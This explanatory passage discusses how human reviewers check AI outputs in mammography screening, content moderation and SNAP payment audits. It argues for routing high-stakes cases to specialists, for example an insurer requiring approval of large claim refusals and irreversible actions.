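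In the same study, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans in the AI group that the system had tagged as normal. They spent a median of 16 seconds on these scans, compared with 30 seconds on scans without a tag and 99 seconds on scans with an alert. If the tag made them less attentive, they may have missed other cancers. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% in the actual study. Skipping those scans would therefore have saved time and missed few of the cancers that radiologists found.

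One person's verdict on an answer can be wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) compared trained reviewers of online content with experts' final decisions. The F1 score for a majority vote of three reviewers was 3.4 points higher than for a single reviewer in one policy area and 2.7 points higher in another. Label errors matter most when an insurer uses the labels to fit a threshold, because every later decision depends on those labels.

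An error that a reviewer fails to correct can also become permanent if the review closes the case. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on payments in the main American food-aid programme, combining AI flags with ordinary review of the cases the AI had not flagged. When the AI missed more errors, 25 jurisdictions still reached their accuracy target, because ordinary review caught some of those errors. When reviewers corrected only 60% of the flagged errors instead of 80%, 24 jurisdictions reached the target. Flagged cases got no further review, so any error the first reviewer left in place stayed there. Random checks should therefore include some cases that a specialist has already approved.

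### Reviewing by stakes

Some cases should go to a person however well the answers agree. For example, if a review costs €5 and a wrong answer costs €50,000, a perfect reviewer pays for itself whenever the chance of error exceeds 1 in 10,000. To show that its accepted answers were that reliable, an insurer would need to check about 30,000 of them at random without finding a single error. Reviewing every answer in such cases is more practical than proving that review is unnecessary.

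The German screening programme applies a similar rule. A binding national guideline requires two radiologists to read each mammogram, whatever the AI reports, and a consensus conference if either finds something suspicious. An insurer could require a specialist's approval for every refusal of a large claim, every payment above a fixed amount and every action it could not reverse. It could then use disagreement across rephrasings to choose which of the remaining cases people read. It could also add a second specialist to a high-stakes case when the AI's answers disagree, but one specialist would still review every such case when they agree.
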